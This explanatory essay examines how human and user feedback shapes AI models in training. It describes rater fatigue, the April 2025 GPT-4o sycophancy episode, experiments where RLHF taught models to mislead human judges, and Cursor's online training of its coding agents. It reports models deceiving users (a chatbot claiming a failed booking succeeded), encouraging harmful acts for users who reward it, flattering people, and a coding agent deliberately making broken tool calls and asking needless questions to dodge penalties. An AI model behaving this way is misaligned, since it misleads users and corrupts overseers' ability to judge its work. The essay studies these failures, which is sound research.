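凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026) describes Katya, a former marketing writer who rated chatbot conversations for the data company Mercor. She had already agreed to install monitoring software on her computer. Her first project had stopped after two days, so when a second offer arrived on a Sunday evening, with a briefing 45 minutes after signing, she accepted. She then worked until she had to sleep. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) includes people with full-time jobs who do this work in their off-hours, so other raters may be tired before they begin.

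### From choices to a reward

Most reward models rely on the Bradley-Terry formula, which links the scores of two answers to the probability that a rater prefers one of them:

P(A preferred to B) = e^(r_A) / (e^(r_A) + e^(r_B)).

Here r_A and r_B are the scores that the reward model gives the two answers. Only the gap between them matters, and the formula can be turned round to find it:

r_A − r_B = ln(p / (1 − p)),

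where p is the share of raters who prefer A. If raters split evenly, the gap is 0. If 70% prefer A, it is 0.85, and if 90% do, it is 2.20. In practice, developers adjust one network to fit a great many choices at once, so it matches any single pair only roughly.

Suppose, using invented figures, that rested raters prefer an accurate answer to a flattering one 70% of the time, but tired raters do so only 40% of the time. The reward model has no information about which raters were tired, so it fits the average across all raters.

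| Labels from tired raters | Preference for the accurate answer | Reward gap | Chatbot gives the accurate answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 0.85 | 99% |
| 50% | 55% | 0.20 | 73% |
| 70% | 49% | −0.04 | 45% |
| All | 40% | −0.41 | 12% |

The last column shows how further training can magnify a small change in the reward, starting from a chatbot that is equally likely to give either answer. In the ideal case that Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk use, training multiplies the odds of the accurate answer by e^(gap/λ), where λ is the strength of the penalty for moving away from the starting model (0.2 in this table). A stronger penalty would keep all four figures closer to 50%.

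Once more than two-thirds of the labels come from tired raters, the flattering answer gets the higher reward. Collecting more labels from the same mix of raters does not correct this systematic error. With 1,000 independent labels, half of them from tired raters, the developers would measure a 55% preference for the less flattering answer, give or take about 3 percentage points, and further labels would only narrow that margin.

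If a platform shows all raters the same prompts in the same order, they label the early prompts while rested and the late ones while tired. The reward model could then learn to reward accuracy on the topics that came first and flattery on those that came last. Shuffling the prompts would spread the effect of fatigue evenly across topics but would not remove it.

Fatigue might instead make people careless. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, model a careless rater as someone who flips a coin. If the tired raters in the example did that, they would prefer the accurate answer 50% of the time. With 70% of labels from tired raters, the average preference for the accurate answer would be 56% and the gap 0.24. Coin flips weaken the reward for accuracy but can't reverse it. The most important thing to find out is therefore whether tired raters lean in a particular direction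 or just guess.

### A hypothesis about strained raters

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk add the rater's state to the Bradley-Terry formula, so the score a person implicitly gives an answer depends on the prompt, the answer and the person's state. The reward model then fits an average over the states raters happened to be in, as in the example above.

They are concerned more with sustained psychological strain than with ordinary tiredness. They suggest that strained raters come to prefer answers that acknowledge feelings at once, validate them without conditions, and put off practical advice. The strain might come from other work for the same company, such as labelling violent or abusive material, or from the comparisons themselves when the prompts concern self-harm or abuse. Most of the public evidence of strain comes from content moderation and safety labelling, and little of it concerns people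 who compare chatbot answers.

The hypothesis leads to five predictions:

- The more distressing material a rater has seen, the more they prefer unconditional validation.
- Affected chatbots show this style most on prompts about trauma or loneliness, and least on factual questions.
- Chatbots trained by different groups of raters under different conditions differ most on emotional prompts.
- When a user is in distress, an affected chatbot offers much more validation than advice or referral.
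- On borderline prompts, such as a mention of suicidal thoughts, it tends to offer support where other chatbots would give a stock refusal.

Only companies that hold records for individual raters can test the first prediction. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose an audit that outsiders could run to test the effects on chatbots. An auditor would write 200 prompts, divided equally among trauma, loneliness, neutral questions and borderline safety cases, and collect at least five answers to each from every chatbot. Software would then measure features such as how early the first validating sentence appears. The researchers plan to try these measurements on three successive versions of Tulu 3 8B, an openly available model.

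Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk have not yet measured the effect. Even if an audit found the predicted style, it could not show that strained raters had caused it, because the company may have wanted a warm chatbot. The first prediction is therefore the most informative. If raters' choices stayed stable over time, after allowing for changes in topic, model and instructions, the hypothesis would lose much of its support.

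A more direct test would be a controlled experiment in which people judge the same comparisons when rested and again after several hours of work, with half the group doing the tired session first. If tired people just guess, every preference should move closer to an even split. If they favour flattery, they should move from accurate answers to flattering ones, even on comparisons where rested people were evenly split.

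### Does rating get worse over time?

In a laboratory study, *Supporting Annotators with Affordances for Efficiently Labeling Conversational Data* (2024), annotators began to show signs of fatigue after about an hour. One crowd worker interviewed for *How Crowd Worker Factors Influence Subjective Annotations* (2023) had to leave the computer every 30 minutes or so when labelling hate speech. Another said that on some days they were annoyed at how sensitive everyone was and might label a borderline tweet as harmless. That would shift labels in one direction rather than add random error, but it is one person's description of their own behaviour.

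In *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora*, Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues (2026) followed three students who labelled the sentiment of about 3,500 tweets in Setswana, a language of southern Africa. Agreement among the students, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce, fell from 0.92 in the first batch to 0.60 in the seventh. Two of the students also increasingly gave the same label several times in a row, which the researchers interpret as working on autopilot.

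Fatigue is only one possible explanation. The later batches coincided with tests and deadlines, and the students spread them over more days. Agreement was 0.98 on tweets that all three labelled within a minute of each other, and 0.65 on those they labelled more than a day apart. The software hid the students' labels from one another, but students working together could still have talked, which may have inflated some of the early agreement. How fast they worked made no difference. Agreement also doesn't measure accuracy, and a fall in it doesn't show who got worse.

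A much larger study found almost no decline. *A Glimpse Far into the Future* (Hata, Krishna and colleagues, 2016) analysed about nine million image annotations from Amazon's crowdsourcing site, Mechanical Turk. Among people who completed at least 100 tasks, image descriptions averaged 97.9% accuracy at the start and 96.6% at the end, which was months later in some cases. In a separate checking task, workers' agreement with the majority rose slightly, from 88.1% to 89.0%.

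Hata and colleagues' results are good evidence that people do not wear out over months of simple work they can leave whenever they like, but weaker evidence about a long shift. The researchers looked at each person's whole time on a task, so the average could hide a dip every evening. All the workers had approval ratings of at least 95%, and most of the tasks had fairly clear answers. Other workers' majority votes also decided what counted as accurate, although the researchers checked 1,000 of these decisions by hand and agreed with 98.2%.

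In *Improving Annotator Selection in Active Learning*, Mortágua (2025) tested software that chooses annotators partly by their mood and fatigue, and found that it reduced labelling errors. But the annotators were simulated, and Mortágua had to assume that each step of fatigue lowered their accuracy by 2% or 4%. The result shows that the software would help if fatigue worked this way, but a simulation cannot show whether it does.

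The evidence is better for the next link, from labelling conditions to the model. *Annotation Sensitivity* (2023) compared different designs of a labelling task and found that the design changed the share of tweets people marked as hateful or offensive, as well as the performance and predictions of models trained on those labels. It did not test the effect of how long people had worked. None of these studies compared chatbot raters' choices early and late in a shift.

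### The same person, a different answer

Raters are often inconsistent whether or not they are tired. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, ten people repeated some of their comparisons three days later without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer in 51 of 75 cases (68%). When they had originally called one answer "slightly better", they chose it again only 59% of the time. The researchers then tested their models on only the stronger preferences.

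Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, looked for such inconsistencies in two existing datasets. In one, a person rated the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on three occasions. In the other, 100 annotators rated how harmful various prompts were. One annotator gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to a differently worded request for much the same thing. People's ratings of two prompts with equivalent meanings differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of cases.

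The inconsistent annotators also rated prompts as less harmful than the more consistent annotators did, by about 13 points on average. For 18.6% of prompts, removing the most inconsistent annotators changed whether the majority judged the prompt harmful. A developer who treats inconsistency as random noise could therefore end up with a more permissive safety model.

Part of this pattern may be arithmetic, because someone who rates almost everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. Strict raters will therefore tend to look more reliable. A flipped majority also doesn't show that the new majority is right. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether removing these annotators would improve a reward model, and they mainly attribute the inconsistency to people forming opinions on the spot. Their results show that unreliable ratings can shift an average, as the fatigue hypothesis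 requires, but not that fatigue causes the unreliability.

### When raters agree on the wrong answer

Companies often judge the quality of ratings by how much raters agree. This works when raters' mistakes are independent, but it can mislead when fatigue pushes them toward the same mistake. For example, if each member of a rested team prefers the accurate answer 70% of the time, two of them will agree on 58% of comparisons (0.7² + 0.3²). If each member of an exhausted team prefers the flattering answer 90% of the time, two of them will agree on 82% (0.9² + 0.1²), so a manager who looked only at agreement would keep the exhausted team.

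Raters can share a bias even when they are not tired. *compar:IA* (2026), which describes a French government website where the public compares chatbots, warns that voters may favour longer, more confident answers or vote without reading both carefully. *Rethinking Emotion Annotations in the Era of Large Language Models* (2024) adds that high agreement can simply mean that the annotators are too similar. An overall figure can also hide a decline. In the Setswana study, agreement across all batches was 0.76, conventionally rated "excellent", but it had fallen to 0.60 by the end.

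Testing the reward model on new ratings from the same people under the same conditions would not reveal the problem either, because the raters would make the same errors again.

Shared conditions also make a large workforce less informative than it looks. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk use a standard correction from survey research, in which the number of raters is divided by

1 + (n − 1)ρ,

where n is the size of each team and ρ measures how similar the judgments within a team are. With teams of 200 and a ρ of 0.1, 1,000 raters provide only as much information as 48 independent ones. In the half-tired example, the margin of error on the 55% would grow from 3 points to about 14. Nobody has measured ρ for chatbot raters.

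### Checks, bonuses and surveillance

One common safeguard is to mix in test items with known answers. These catch raters who are not reading, but the answers have to be obvious, so a tired rater may still get them right. Ghafouri and colleagues still found inconsistency among annotators who passed such checks.

Experts can also review a sample of each person's choices, but the sample has to be large because careful and careless raters produce similar records when two answers are nearly equally good. Liu and colleagues calculated that for three of the four preference datasets they studied, an expert would need to review about 100 to 500 choices to tell a careful rater from a careless one reliably. Checking someone who makes 1,000 choices a week could therefore take so much of the expert's time that the company might as well have the expert do the rating.

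They suggest secretly repeating some comparisons and checking whether the rater chooses the same answer again. In their model, the probability of a match is

1/2 + η(1 − δ)/2,

where η is the share of comparisons that the rater treats carefully and δ measures how often careful raters change their minds. This needs no expert, but it cannot separate carelessness from indecision. A match rate of 68%, as in the three-day experiment, could come from people who were careful only 36% of the time and never changed their minds, or from people who were always careful but often undecided. It also rewards any stable habit. A rater who always picks the longer answer would score 100%.

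Repeated items could be more useful if companies placed one copy near the start of a shift and the other near the end. If a rater switched from accurate to flattering answers much more often than the reverse, the repeats would show a change that ordinary checks miss.

Companies can then tie pay to the results. Liu and colleagues compare a fixed bonus for passing a threshold with pay that rises steadily with measured quality. In their theory, both approach the best possible arrangement as the company checks more choices, but steadily rising pay approaches it faster. If the company checks four times as many choices, the shortfall drops to about a quarter of its previous size with rising pay, and to a little under half with a fixed bonus.

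The theory assumes that people adjust their effort to the contract, but Hata and colleagues found little sign of this in an experiment with 1,134 workers. They varied the accuracy required for work to be accepted, and people carried on at their usual level. Those who fell short of a strict threshold tended to leave. A strict standard may therefore improve a dataset mainly by changing who produces it. It could also narrow the range of people whose preferences the chatbot learns, especially where there is no correct answer and a "low-quality" rater may only have unusual tastes.

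Hata and colleagues also found that a worker's first five tasks predicted their later accuracy to within 3.4 percentage points on average, and suggested that companies could relax their checks on people who start well. This would save money on simple image tasks, but on long shifts of difficult comparisons it would remove the checks just when fatigue might begin to affect the ratings.

Closer monitoring might catch more lapses, but it may also add to workers' strain. Hetzscholdt (2026) reports in *On 27 October 2026 privacy group noyb filed five GDPR complaints* that noyb accused Scale AI of unlawfully tracking people who train AI through its Outlier platform. Time targets are also risky, because a rater who has too little time to read both answers can still meet the target by choosing the one that looks better at a glance. Paying for waiting time and breaks would give raters less reason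 to work when exhausted, and a company could test whether this improves their choices by introducing it for half of them first.

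## People who both train a chatbot and judge it

Tired or stressed raters can distort a reward, but even rested raters miss some errors. Chatbot developers often use human judgment both as the reward during training and as the test of whether the new model is better. A blind spot in that judgment can then affect both the training and the test, as in the driving example with 1,000 faults.

*When Your AIs Deceive You* describes an early demonstration of RLHF in which a robot hand was supposed to grab a ball. The person rating it saw the scene from only one angle and could not tell whether the hand had grabbed the ball or had just moved between the ball and the camera. If the same person had tested the finished robot through the same camera, the robot would have passed.

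The same thing can happen with a chatbot. Suppose it answers 600 of 1,000 questions correctly, and people approve all the correct answers and a quarter of the wrong ones, so its approval rate is 70%. Developers then train it on people's approval. It gets better at arguing for its wrong answers, and people now approve half of them. Its approval rate rises to 80%, but its accuracy is still 60%.

This can happen even if different people supply the ratings and run the final test, as long as the same things impress them.

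### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

ChatGPT users can press a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button under an answer. In spring 2025, OpenAI used these ratings to train an update to GPT-4o, a ChatGPT model, and to help decide whether to release the update. The update made the model noticeably more sycophantic, meaning it flattered people and agreed with them when it should not have. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

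OpenAI trains such updates partly with several reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. The April update added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data. OpenAI considers this data useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong.

Before the release, OpenAI ran automated tests and safety tests, and its own experts chatted with the model. It also ran an A/B test, comparing the reactions of a small number of users who tried the new version with those of other users. Such tests use measures such as thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, choices between two answers shown side by side, and how people use the product. A model that had learned to earn a thumbs-up therefore had an advantage in the test.

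The results of the A/B tests and most of the automated tests were good, but none of the tests OpenAI required for a release tracked sycophancy. Some of the experts said the model "felt" slightly off. OpenAI had to choose between their impressions and the figures, and it released the model because the users who had tried it liked it. It later said this was the wrong call.

Four employees gave more detail in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation republished by Khaleej Times. Users in the A/B test preferred answers from a version known internally as HH and were more likely to return to it daily. The doubts came from Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone.

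Accounts differ on how specific the team's warning was. OpenAI wrote that its hands-on testers had not explicitly flagged sycophancy and that some were more concerned about tone and style. The Decoder's *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions*, which summarises the same investigation, reports that the team found HH too sycophantic and that management approved it anyway.

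OpenAI began the rollout on Thursday 24 April and completed it the next day. By Sunday the company could see that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night OpenAI changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives with every conversation, to reduce the problem. On Monday 28 April it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours. According to The Decoder, that version also had problems with sycophancy.

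Users liked the model in the A/B test but complained about it within days, perhaps because people enjoy one flattering answer and object only after they have seen many. A thumbs-up records the first reaction. OpenAI said in its initial statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

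### Several changes at once

Besides adding the thumbs data, OpenAI's update included fresher data and changed how the model used memory, among other things. The company's early assessment was that each change had looked beneficial individually but that together they may have made the model sycophantic. It believes the combined changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

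Suppose the main reward favours an honest answer over a flattering one by 3 points, and two changes each shift the balance 2 points towards flattery. The honest answer still scores 1 point higher with either change alone, but 1 point lower with both. A developer who tested the changes separately would see no problem. OpenAI did test the combined model, but mostly with measures that could not detect this fault.

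OpenAI's account does not compare the update with and without the thumbs reward, so outsiders cannot tell how much that reward contributed to the model's sycophancy. The episode is better evidence about the final test, in which user ratings did not reveal the sycophancy and helped persuade the company to release the update.

Afterwards, OpenAI committed to treating problems such as deception or an unsuitable personality as reasons to block a launch, even if the A/B results were good and the only evidence against the model was testers' impressions. It began adding sycophancy tests to its release process, promised to give hands-on testing more weight, and said it would sometimes let volunteers try a model before release. In its initial statement, it had said it would give much more weight to long-term satisfaction when using feedback.

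The commitment to block launches addresses the conflict most directly, because it lets a tester's judgment outweigh the kind of rating that helped train the model. Volunteers may enjoy flattery as much as the users in the A/B test did. Measuring long-term satisfaction could help if people tire of flattery, but daily return visits would be a poor measure of it, since HH did well on those.

### Why people reward agreement

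Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, found that 11 AI models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than humans did. In one experiment on how such answers affect people, described in their 2025 preprint, they asked 804 participants to imagine being in a dispute where an online community had judged them to be in the wrong. Each participant then read an AI answer that either supported them or sided with the community.

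People who read the supportive answer rated themselves about 62% higher on how right they had been than those who read the critical one. They also rated the quality of the answer 9% higher. In another experiment, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot. Those who had the sycophantic version also rated its answers about 9% higher and were more willing to use it again. They were about 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship.

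Training a model on these quality ratings would reward the answers that left people with a worse understanding of the dispute. Cheng and colleagues did not train a model this way, so their experiments show that the incentive exists but not how strongly it would affect a chatbot.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out mathematically when training increases sycophancy. Suppose a user's question contains a false belief. Let p be the probability that the model agrees with the belief before training, and let Δ be the average reward for answers that agree minus the average reward for answers that correct the user. If the training is gentle, the probability of agreement changes by about

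β · p(1 − p) · Δ,

where β is how strongly training pushes the model towards high rewards. (It equals 1 divided by λ, the penalty for moving away from the starting model.) If p is 20%, Δ is 0.5 and β is 1, agreement rises by about 8 percentage points, to 28%. If p is only 1%, the same reward adds about half a point. Training therefore has the largest effect on questions where the model already wavers between agreeing and correcting.

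Raters' preferences determine Δ, but it can be negative even if raters usually prefer agreement, because a reward model also learns how strong each preference is. Suppose that in nine comparisons out of ten, 55% of raters prefer the agreeing answer, and in the tenth only 5% do. The Bradley-Terry formula gives a reward gap of 0.2 for each of the nine and −2.9 for the tenth. The average gap is about −0.1, so training would make the chatbot slightly less sycophantic.

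Shapira and colleagues tested how often rewards favour agreement in practice, using factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer. For each question, they generated 64 answers that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored them with publicly available reward models. The endorsements had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the questions. Having a chatbot write several answers and keeping the highest-scoring one increased agreement with the user on these questions and reduced it on the rest.

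On most of these questions the reward was higher for the truthful answer, so ratings do not always produce flattery. But a chatbot trained on such a reward would still learn to confirm a substantial share of its users' mistakes.

Shapira and colleagues suspect that the problem is worse when the person who wrote the question also rates the answer. Someone whose question contains a mistake probably believes it and may mark a correct answer down for contradicting them, whereas a paid rater may spot the mistake. ChatGPT users rate answers to their own questions whenever they press the thumbs-up or thumbs-down button. The researchers have not tested the idea, but a developer could do so by asking both the people who wrote the questions and other people to rate the same answers.

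One proposed remedy is to subtract a penalty from the reward whenever an answer agrees with a false belief. A suitable penalty would provably stop training from increasing agreement while changing the model's other behaviour as little as possible. But the penalty depends on software that recognises agreement, and a model could learn to exploit that software's mistakes, for example by endorsing a belief more subtly.

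### An experiment with misled judges

Wen and colleagues measured how often people approved a model's answers and how often those answers were correct. They trained the model Llama-2-7B to answer two-choice questions about passages averaging about 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words) and to argue for its choice. They trained a second model, Deepseek-Coder-7B, to solve programming problems.

The judges were 35 people hired through the freelancing site Upwork, who had three minutes for each answer, and ten students, who had ten minutes for each program. They did not know whether an answer came from the model before or after RLHF, and they earned more if they judged it correctly.

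These judges had not supplied the ratings that trained the models. One question-answering reward came from earlier human evaluations of similar arguments, and the other from votes on Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare chatbots. The programming reward came from the two simple tests mentioned earlier. The students' verdicts correlated with this reward at 0.59, almost as well as with each other (0.63) and better than with actual correctness (0.49), so the reward and the judges had similar weaknesses.

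| Task and source of the reward | Rise in approval | Wrong answers that judges accepted | Judgments that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, earlier evaluations | 6.0 points | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% |
| Questions, Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 points | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
| Programs, two simple tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

The models' correctness barely improved in any of the three setups. In the first, the judges were wrong 58.5% of the time after training, which is worse than random guessing.

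Between 71% and 90% of the judges, depending on the setup, made more errors after the training, so a few gullible judges do not explain the result. The students put in at least as much effort as before, spending slightly longer on programs from the trained model (558 seconds against 540) and writing slightly more tests. The trained question-answering models produced more consistent arguments for wrong answers and more convincing invented evidence. The trained coding model produced programs that were harder to read, so the students had to rely more on their own tests, which the faulty programs often passed.

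### What the re-examination found

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll planned to build on this experiment, but when they reran it, their trained question-answering models chose the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time. They traced this to what they consider serious bugs, which they describe in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, posted in December 2025 and presented in 2026 at ICLR, a machine-learning conference.

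During training, the code cut the text the model received to about 480 tokens, roughly a tenth of an average passage. Chandna and colleagues used GPT-4o to check whether the shortened passages still contained enough information to identify the right answer, and it classified 86–89% as insufficient. The reward model received none of the passage, only the question, the two possible answers and the argument. Because the model usually could not work out the right answer and the reward model could not check it, a persuasive argument was almost the only way to earn a higher reward.

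The programming setup had a milder version of the problem. It cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens. The token limit may have encouraged the dense code that the students found hard to read.

Chandna and colleagues corrected the one setup of the three that used Chatbot Arena votes. They gave the full passage to both the model and the reward model, and switched to Llama-3.1-8B because the original model could not handle such long texts. They also had the model explain its reasoning before it answered, and rewrote the reward model's instructions. Accuracy then rose from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original experiment it had fallen from about 52% to about 50%. The corrected model's reward rose because it answered more questions correctly.

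In a further run, Chandna and colleagues kept the new model and instructions but removed most of the text again. Accuracy stayed close to chance, but it no longer fell as the reward rose. The missing text therefore explains why the model learned so little. It can't fully explain why accuracy fell in the original experiment, because the different model or the new instructions must also have mattered. The paper attributes the reward hacking entirely to the missing information, which is a stronger claim than this run supports.

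The researchers did not repeat the part of the experiment with human judges, so it is unclear how often people would accept wrong answers from the corrected model. They also left the other two setups uncorrected, partly because a single run took eight powerful processors about three days. They expect the other question-answering setup to have the same fault, since its reward model never saw the passages either. For programming, they would be "somewhat surprised" if the bugs explained most of the effect.

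Chandna and colleagues consider it clearly true in theory that training on human feedback gives a model an incentive to mislead people, and they say this has already happened in products trained on user feedback. But they doubt whether the experiment shows how strong the effect is in ordinary RLHF, which relies on paid annotators.

In a reply published with the re-examination, the original researchers stand by their claim that the deception was unintended. They say they never instructed the models to deceive people or rewarded them for doing so, and that they withheld the passage from the reward model to imitate raters who have too little time to check a long text. They add that popular training software often shortens texts, and that many companies lack the computing power to avoid this.

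The reply is partly convincing, because raters do approve answers without reading the source. But the judges in the experiment had the passage and three minutes to search it, so they could at least check a quotation, which the reward model could not do. The original paper also presents the setup as standard and, according to Chandna and colleagues, never mentions the missing text. A developer who wanted correct answers would normally make sure the model could read the passage it was asked about.

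### What evidence remains

The two question-answering results show what can happen when neither the model nor the reward has enough information to distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones. Developers can face this problem whenever raters cannot check an answer. But the figures are a poor guide to how much ordinary RLHF misleads people. The programming result is more reliable, although it depends on ten students and one model, and the increase in the students' error rates was only just statistically significant (p = 0.049).

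Evidence about user ratings does not depend on this dispute. Carroll, who advised the re-examination, had earlier helped lead a study of the same incentive, *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024). The researchers trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on positive and negative feedback from simulated users, played by other language models. In one scenario, the chatbot tried to make a booking, such as a flight, but the booking tool failed. The users could not see the failure and tended to give negative feedback if the chatbot mentioned it. The chatbot learned to tell them that the booking had succeeded.

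In another scenario, users told the chatbot they were tempted to do something harmful, such as take drugs. Some rewarded it for encouraging them, while others rewarded sensible advice. Even when only 2% of users rewarded encouragement, the chatbot learned to recognise them from clues in their background and encouraged them, while giving the others appropriate advice. A tester who tried 50 typical conversations would meet one such user on average, with about a 36% chance of meeting none.

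Williams and colleagues also ran standard sycophancy and toxicity tests on the trained models, which often scored no worse than before the training. When they mixed safety examples into the training, the models did better on the safety tests, but the harmful behaviour fell only slightly. A test that doesn't depend on users' ratings can therefore still miss what the model learned from those ratings.

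Because the researchers designed some of the simulated users to reward harmful answers, the study cannot show how many real people do so. The GPT-4o episode involved real users, but OpenAI changed several things at once. A more informative experiment would be to train two copies of a chatbot that differ only in whether the reward includes thumbs data, then test both on questions with known answers.

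For paid raters, the obvious next step is to repeat Wen and colleagues' human study with the corrected model. Even if the model answers more questions correctly, people might accept a larger share of its remaining errors, because they had learned to trust it or because it argues better. Overall accuracy would not show this, so the researchers would again have to count how many of the wrong answers people accepted.

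## Coding agents and the developers who supervise them

A programmer who uses a coding agent gives feedback just by working, whereas ChatGPT users have to press a button to rate an answer. A coding agent is an AI system that writes code, edits files and runs commands for a programmer. The programmer keeps or deletes its changes, asks it to try again, and approves or refuses the commands it proposes. Programmers make these decisions to protect their projects, but a company can also record the decisions and train the agent on them.

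Cursor, which makes a code editor, has described how it did this training but revealed little about how carefully users checked the agent's work. Anthropic has measured how carefully users check the work of its own coding agent, Claude Code, without saying whether it trains on their approvals.

Cursor became Grok Build at the end of November 2026, as Bonifacic reported in *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* (2026). The company published its accounts of the training under the old name. In *SpaceX Renames Cursor Grok Build, and Agents Did the Heavy Lifting* (2026), Smith calls checking the agents' work the growing bottleneck in software development.

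### Learning from the Tab key

Cursor first trained a smaller model on its users' reactions. The model, called Tab, predicts a programmer's next change and shows it as a suggestion, which the programmer accepts by pressing the Tab key. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, give a simplified version of the reward: 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one, and 0 for showing nothing. If p is the probability that the programmer accepts, the average reward for showing a suggestion is

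0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25.

The model therefore does best by making a suggestion only when the chance of acceptance is above 25%.

After this training, Tab made 21% fewer suggestions, and its acceptance rate was 28% higher. For example, if the old model made 100 suggestions and programmers accepted 30, the new one would make 79 and they would still accept about 30. The improvement came almost entirely from leaving out suggestions that people didn't want.

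The reward depends on what the programmer thinks of a suggestion when it appears. A suggestion with a subtle bug earns the full 0.75 if the programmer doesn't notice the bug.

### A new version every five hours

Composer, Cursor's coding agent, takes on whole tasks instead of single changes. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, describe a training loop with five steps:

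1. Cursor gives users the current version and collects billions of tokens from their sessions.
2. Software converts the users' reactions into rewards.
3. Training adjusts the model to earn higher rewards.
4. Cursor runs the new version through a set of tests, including its own benchmark, to check that nothing has become significantly worse.
5. If the results are good, Cursor releases the new version and the loop starts again.

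The loop takes about five hours, so Cursor can release several versions in a day. Speed matters because the method works best when people react to the same version that Cursor is training. Training on reactions to an older version is more likely to reinforce a behavior past the point where it helps.

Cursor keeps the details of the reward secret. In the Sequoia Capital podcast interview *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, research lead Federico Cassano said only that Cursor looks for signs that a user was "happy or sad" about a response. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether Composer is rewarded when a user approves a command.

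Cassano also explained that Cursor trains Composer in simulations first because people would not use a bad model long enough to provide any feedback. A simulation also lets the model attempt the same task 16 or 128 times and learn from the differences, whereas a real user's request produces one attempt, and a bad attempt wastes that person's time.

In an A/B test of Composer 1.5, the share of edits that stayed in users' code rose by 2.28%, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and responses arrived 10.3% faster. Cursor published these changes without the underlying rates or margins of error. If the 2.28% is a relative change and users previously kept 800 of every 1,000 edits, they would now keep about 818. That gain is small, but a company that releases several versions a day may be able to accumulate many of them.

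The first two measures depend on users' reactions, as the training does, so this test has the same weakness as OpenAI's test of its GPT-4o update. Developers may keep an edit because it is good or because they haven't read it properly. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers for *From Delegation to Action Approval*. Only about half said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, and more than two-thirds agreed that line-by-line review could not keep up. Cursor's benchmark provides a separate check, but only on the kinds of task it includes.

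### Two ways to avoid a bad score

Composer calls tools to do things like read a file or run a command. Sometimes it writes a call incorrectly and the tool cannot run. Cursor originally discarded examples with these broken calls from the training data, so they could never receive a bad score. Composer then learned to make broken calls on purpose when it was likely to fail at a task.

Suppose a success earns 1 point and a failure loses 1. If Composer completes a certain kind of task 20% of the time, a genuine attempt averages −0.6 points (0.2 − 0.8), so training will make genuine attempts at such tasks less common. Training never penalises the broken calls, so they become more common by comparison.

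Cursor fixed this by counting broken calls as failures. In the example, a broken call would then score −1, which is worse than trying. Jackson and colleagues do not say how they found the problem. Its cause resembles that in the earlier route example, where developers deleted the dead ends.

The second problem was less obvious. Part of Composer's reward depended on the edits it made, and it learned to ask a clarifying question when an edit was risky because it could not lose points for code it had not written. Cursor wants Composer to ask when a request is ambiguous, but the reward never penalized asking too often more than editing. Without a correction, Composer would have made fewer and fewer edits.

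Tab's reward also gives 0 for doing nothing, but this works as intended because a programmer who sees no suggestion keeps typing, whereas one who asked for an edit and got an unnecessary question has to answer it and wait again. Cursor's staff noticed through monitoring that the number of edits was falling, and changed the reward to stabilise it. They have not published the new formula.

### Do real users expose cheating?

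Jackson and colleagues accept that real-time training increases the risk of reward hacking, because the model can exploit a fault anywhere from data collection to reward calculation. But they argue that reward hacking is also harder to get away with. In a simulation, a model that cheats gets a higher score, and nothing outside the simulation contradicts the score. Real users need working code and are "less forgiving", so each attempt to cheat in effect produces a bug report.

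This argument is reasonable for faults that annoy people straight away, but Cursor's own examples only partly support it. Users presumably saw some of the broken calls and unnecessary questions, yet the reward did not penalise either until Cursor changed it. The company discovered the problem with the questions through its own monitoring. Cursor also does not compare how long these tricks lasted with how long they would have lasted in a simulation.

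Composer usually receives feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit, but some faults take much longer to appear. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 65% of developers had noticed their code becoming more complex, bloated or hard to maintain over time. About half also found it difficult to spot problems in an agent's plausible-looking code. If a user keeps an edit today and discovers in three months that it has made the program hard to change, training will already have rewarded the wrong behaviour.

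Users' reactions can still contain useful information about whether code works. In *The Verification Horizon*, the Qwen Team (2026) trained a coding model on sessions in which annotators had marked each of the agent's responses as positive, neutral or negative. It solved 59.8% of the software repair tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a public benchmark, compared with 54.2% for a model trained only to imitate the sessions. On a private benchmark, the figures were 28.1% and 14.8%. Benchmark results depend less on users' opinions than the share of edits users keep does.

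The Qwen Team calls users "the most faithful verifiers" but warns that training widens the gap between any reward and what people want. It also found that discarding the negative stretches of a session lowered the imitating model's average score on three benchmarks from 41.8% to 37.2%.

### What users approve in Claude Code

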